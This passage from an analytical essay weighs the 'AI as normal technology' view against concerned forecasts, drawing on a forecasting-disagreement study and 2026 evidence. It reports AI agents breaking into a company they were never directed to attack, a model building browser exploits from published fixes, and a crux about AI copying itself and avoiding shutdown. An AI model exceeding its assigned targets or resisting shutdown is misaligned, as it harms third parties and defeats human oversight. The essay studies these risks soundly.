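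Most of the dispute is about whether AI can automate research and what it would be like afterward, but some of it is about the present. Narayanan and Kapoor complain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people can't even agree on how fast AI is spreading now. One popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. They reply that these users were curious early adopters, and that the next 100 million took about a year.

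The statement's prediction that AI before strong AGI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods also looks dated. In May 2026 Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They found that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Yet they accepted the "mounting evidence" that agents can work almost autonomously for very long periods on certain kinds of task. Narayanan was a co-author. That evidence supports a 3 for what agents can do, though Narayanan and Kapoor could still give a 2 for what most organisations let agents do.

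### A normal economy with abnormal risks

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, finds that the economic evidence fits the normal-technology view well. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average, unemployment was under 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. But he takes seriously the possibility that AI will start improving itself, and quotes the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60 percent chance by 2028. That would distinguish AI from cars, which he notes changed the world without turning themselves into more advanced machines.

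Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month in a second Knight First Amendment Institute essay. By their account, Thompson thinks that AI's risks are abnormal because its capabilities emerge in ways even developers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures such as barring companies from selling dangerous products. Their economic argument depends on slow adoption, but they concede that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", which leaves room for Thompson's position. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

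Proponents of the normal-technology view think defenders can keep up with attackers, and offer software security as the precedent. For years, automated tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download the tools, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. Teenagers brought down leading shopping websites before defences improved. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, issuing repairs faster and building safer browsers, and governments didn't restrict access to computers.

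For AI they recommend the same approach, which they call resilience. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get help to test their defences, and companies that make DNA to order would screen what customers request. They prefer this to restricting access to AI. Nuclear controls worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, but they see no comparable bottleneck for AI, since rivals can match a frontier model within months. A few months' delay is useful mainly as time to prepare. They admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, so their alternative also depends on work that hasn't been done.

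The reply is stronger on misuse than on loss of control. Older flaw-finding tools run where someone points them, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Better defences would help against such agents too, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but we can't tell from the history of the older tools how much.

Thompson's mixed position is consistent because it compares AI with different historical technologies for different outcomes. For the economy, the normal-technology scores match AI with electricity and the internet. For misuse, a forecaster should score diffusion at 4, capital intensity at 0 and autonomy at 3, since an attacker can download a model and run it immediately. The internet is then the closest match, five points away, if destructive ceiling stays at 1. If the forecaster instead raises destructive ceiling to 4 and gives it more than one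 and a half times the weight of the other attributes, genetic engineering becomes the closest match.

Narayanan and Kapoor also change precedents from one outcome to another:

| Outcome | Precedents they use | Precedents that others prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Economic change | Electricity, computers, the internet | Social media and smartphones |
| Accidents during a race between countries | Nuclear power | Nuclear weapons |
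| Misuse | Software security, encryption | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
| Loss of control | None | A more intelligent species displacing others |

Proponents of the normal-technology view compare AI to nuclear power, which is a good example of matching the precedent to the expected outcome. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. An accident at a power station mostly harms the country that built it, and the public backlash held the industry back in many places. Proponents expect careless use of AI to do local harm in the same way, which gives governments a reason to regulate it. The argument doesn't cover AI that copies itself across borders.

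### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

The species comparison in the last row comes from an experiment in which people on both sides tried to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran it with 22 people for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023, and describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related subjects. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

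They spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their main job was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would mostly be known by 2030 and would most change someone's forecast for 2100.

The two groups hardly changed their forecasts. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, still about 170 times higher.

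Rosenberg and colleagues could rule out some explanations, or at least weaken them:

| Possible explanation | Finding |
|---|---|
| The groups misunderstood each other | Unlikely, since each could summarise the other's arguments well |
| They disagreed about whether powerful AI would come by 2100 | No, since the medians were 90 percent for sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned |
| They expected different things by 2030 | Mostly no, since one of the best cruxes would close only about 5 percent of the gap |
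| They expected different things in the long run | Yes, on AI's goals, its speed of progress and society's response |
| They had different starting assumptions about the world | Often |

The 5 percent figure comes from a question about whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The median pair of participants started 22.7 percentage points apart and could expect the answer to bring them about 1.2 points closer. Near-term economic effects, a large part of the public argument, were not strong cruxes. The researchers point out that a question able to settle most of a large disagreement would probably have reduced it already.

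The two groups disagreed most about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. They were closer on the chance that, over the next thousand years, AI would cause at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being. The concerned group put it at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent, but the sceptics spread the danger over a much longer period.

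The groups' codes for AI matched on cognitive ability but differed on autonomy and destructive ceiling. They disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and about whether it would remain difficult for AI to kill everyone. These disagreements reflected different reference classes. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from species, since the arrival of humans often led to the extinction of large mammals. Two people can agree on every code for AI and still disagree about which of these reference classes to use.

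The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several steps. One reader of the results suggested that this may come from their position more than their temperament, because anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen. That is plausible, but it doesn't make long arguments more reliable.

The organisers recruited these people because they disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence about opinion in general. The models of early 2023 were also far weaker than today's, and the sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would.

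### What would move each side

Narayanan and Kapoor name some of the observations below themselves. Others follow from their arguments or from those of their opponents.

| Code | Would raise the normal-technology code | Would lower the *AI 2027* code | Seen by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI improves itself with little human help | AI does most research tasks, but progress doesn't speed up | The first in part, the second no |
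| Diffusion | Hospitals, courts and similar institutions quickly hand over important decisions | Strong AGI exists, but firms take decades to adopt it | Neither |
| Destructive ceiling | AI helps attackers more than defenders, or enables a worse weapon | Models get much more capable for years without gaining dangerous abilities | The first in part, the second no |

The score for autonomy has changed most. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improvement could prove them wrong, but in 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. The faster progress METR found at Anthropic is a step toward self-improvement, although people still direct the research. The *AI 2027* forecasters have already brought their dates forward in response.

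Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than their scores. In July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement occurs, and told researchers to take that possibility seriously. On 10 November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research group and put the prospects of self-improvement first among the topics on which society needs evidence.

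They also say that no new model should change anyone's mind about their view, because the view concerns what happens after a model exists. By that standard, most laboratory news, including the mathematical results of 2026, doesn't count against it. The view would be very hard to test if they named no other evidence that counts, but they are turning their benchmarking project into an early-warning system for agents that could transform real work.

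On diffusion, the 2026 evidence so far favours the normal-technology view, because people still use generative AI in only a small share of work hours. But the diffusion score of 4 for *AI 2027* applies only after strong AGI, and *AI 2027* also predicted gradual adoption before then. Slow adoption today therefore gives little reason to prefer one view over the other.

The evidence on destructive ceiling is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor said that advances in finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. But GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from the browser's published security fixes, so publishing them helped attackers. This case involves one browser and one kind of attack, and nobody has died from it, so it weakens the argument that defenders benefit more but doesn't justify a destructive ceiling score above 1.

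The agents' break-ins resemble the behaviour in the crux about copying and shutdown, but they don't settle it, because breaking into another company's computers is easier than surviving there while people try to remove you. A clear demonstration that AI can survive such attempts would probably move the sceptics more than anything else on the list. The concerned group said it would worry less if models kept improving until 2030 without showing this ability.
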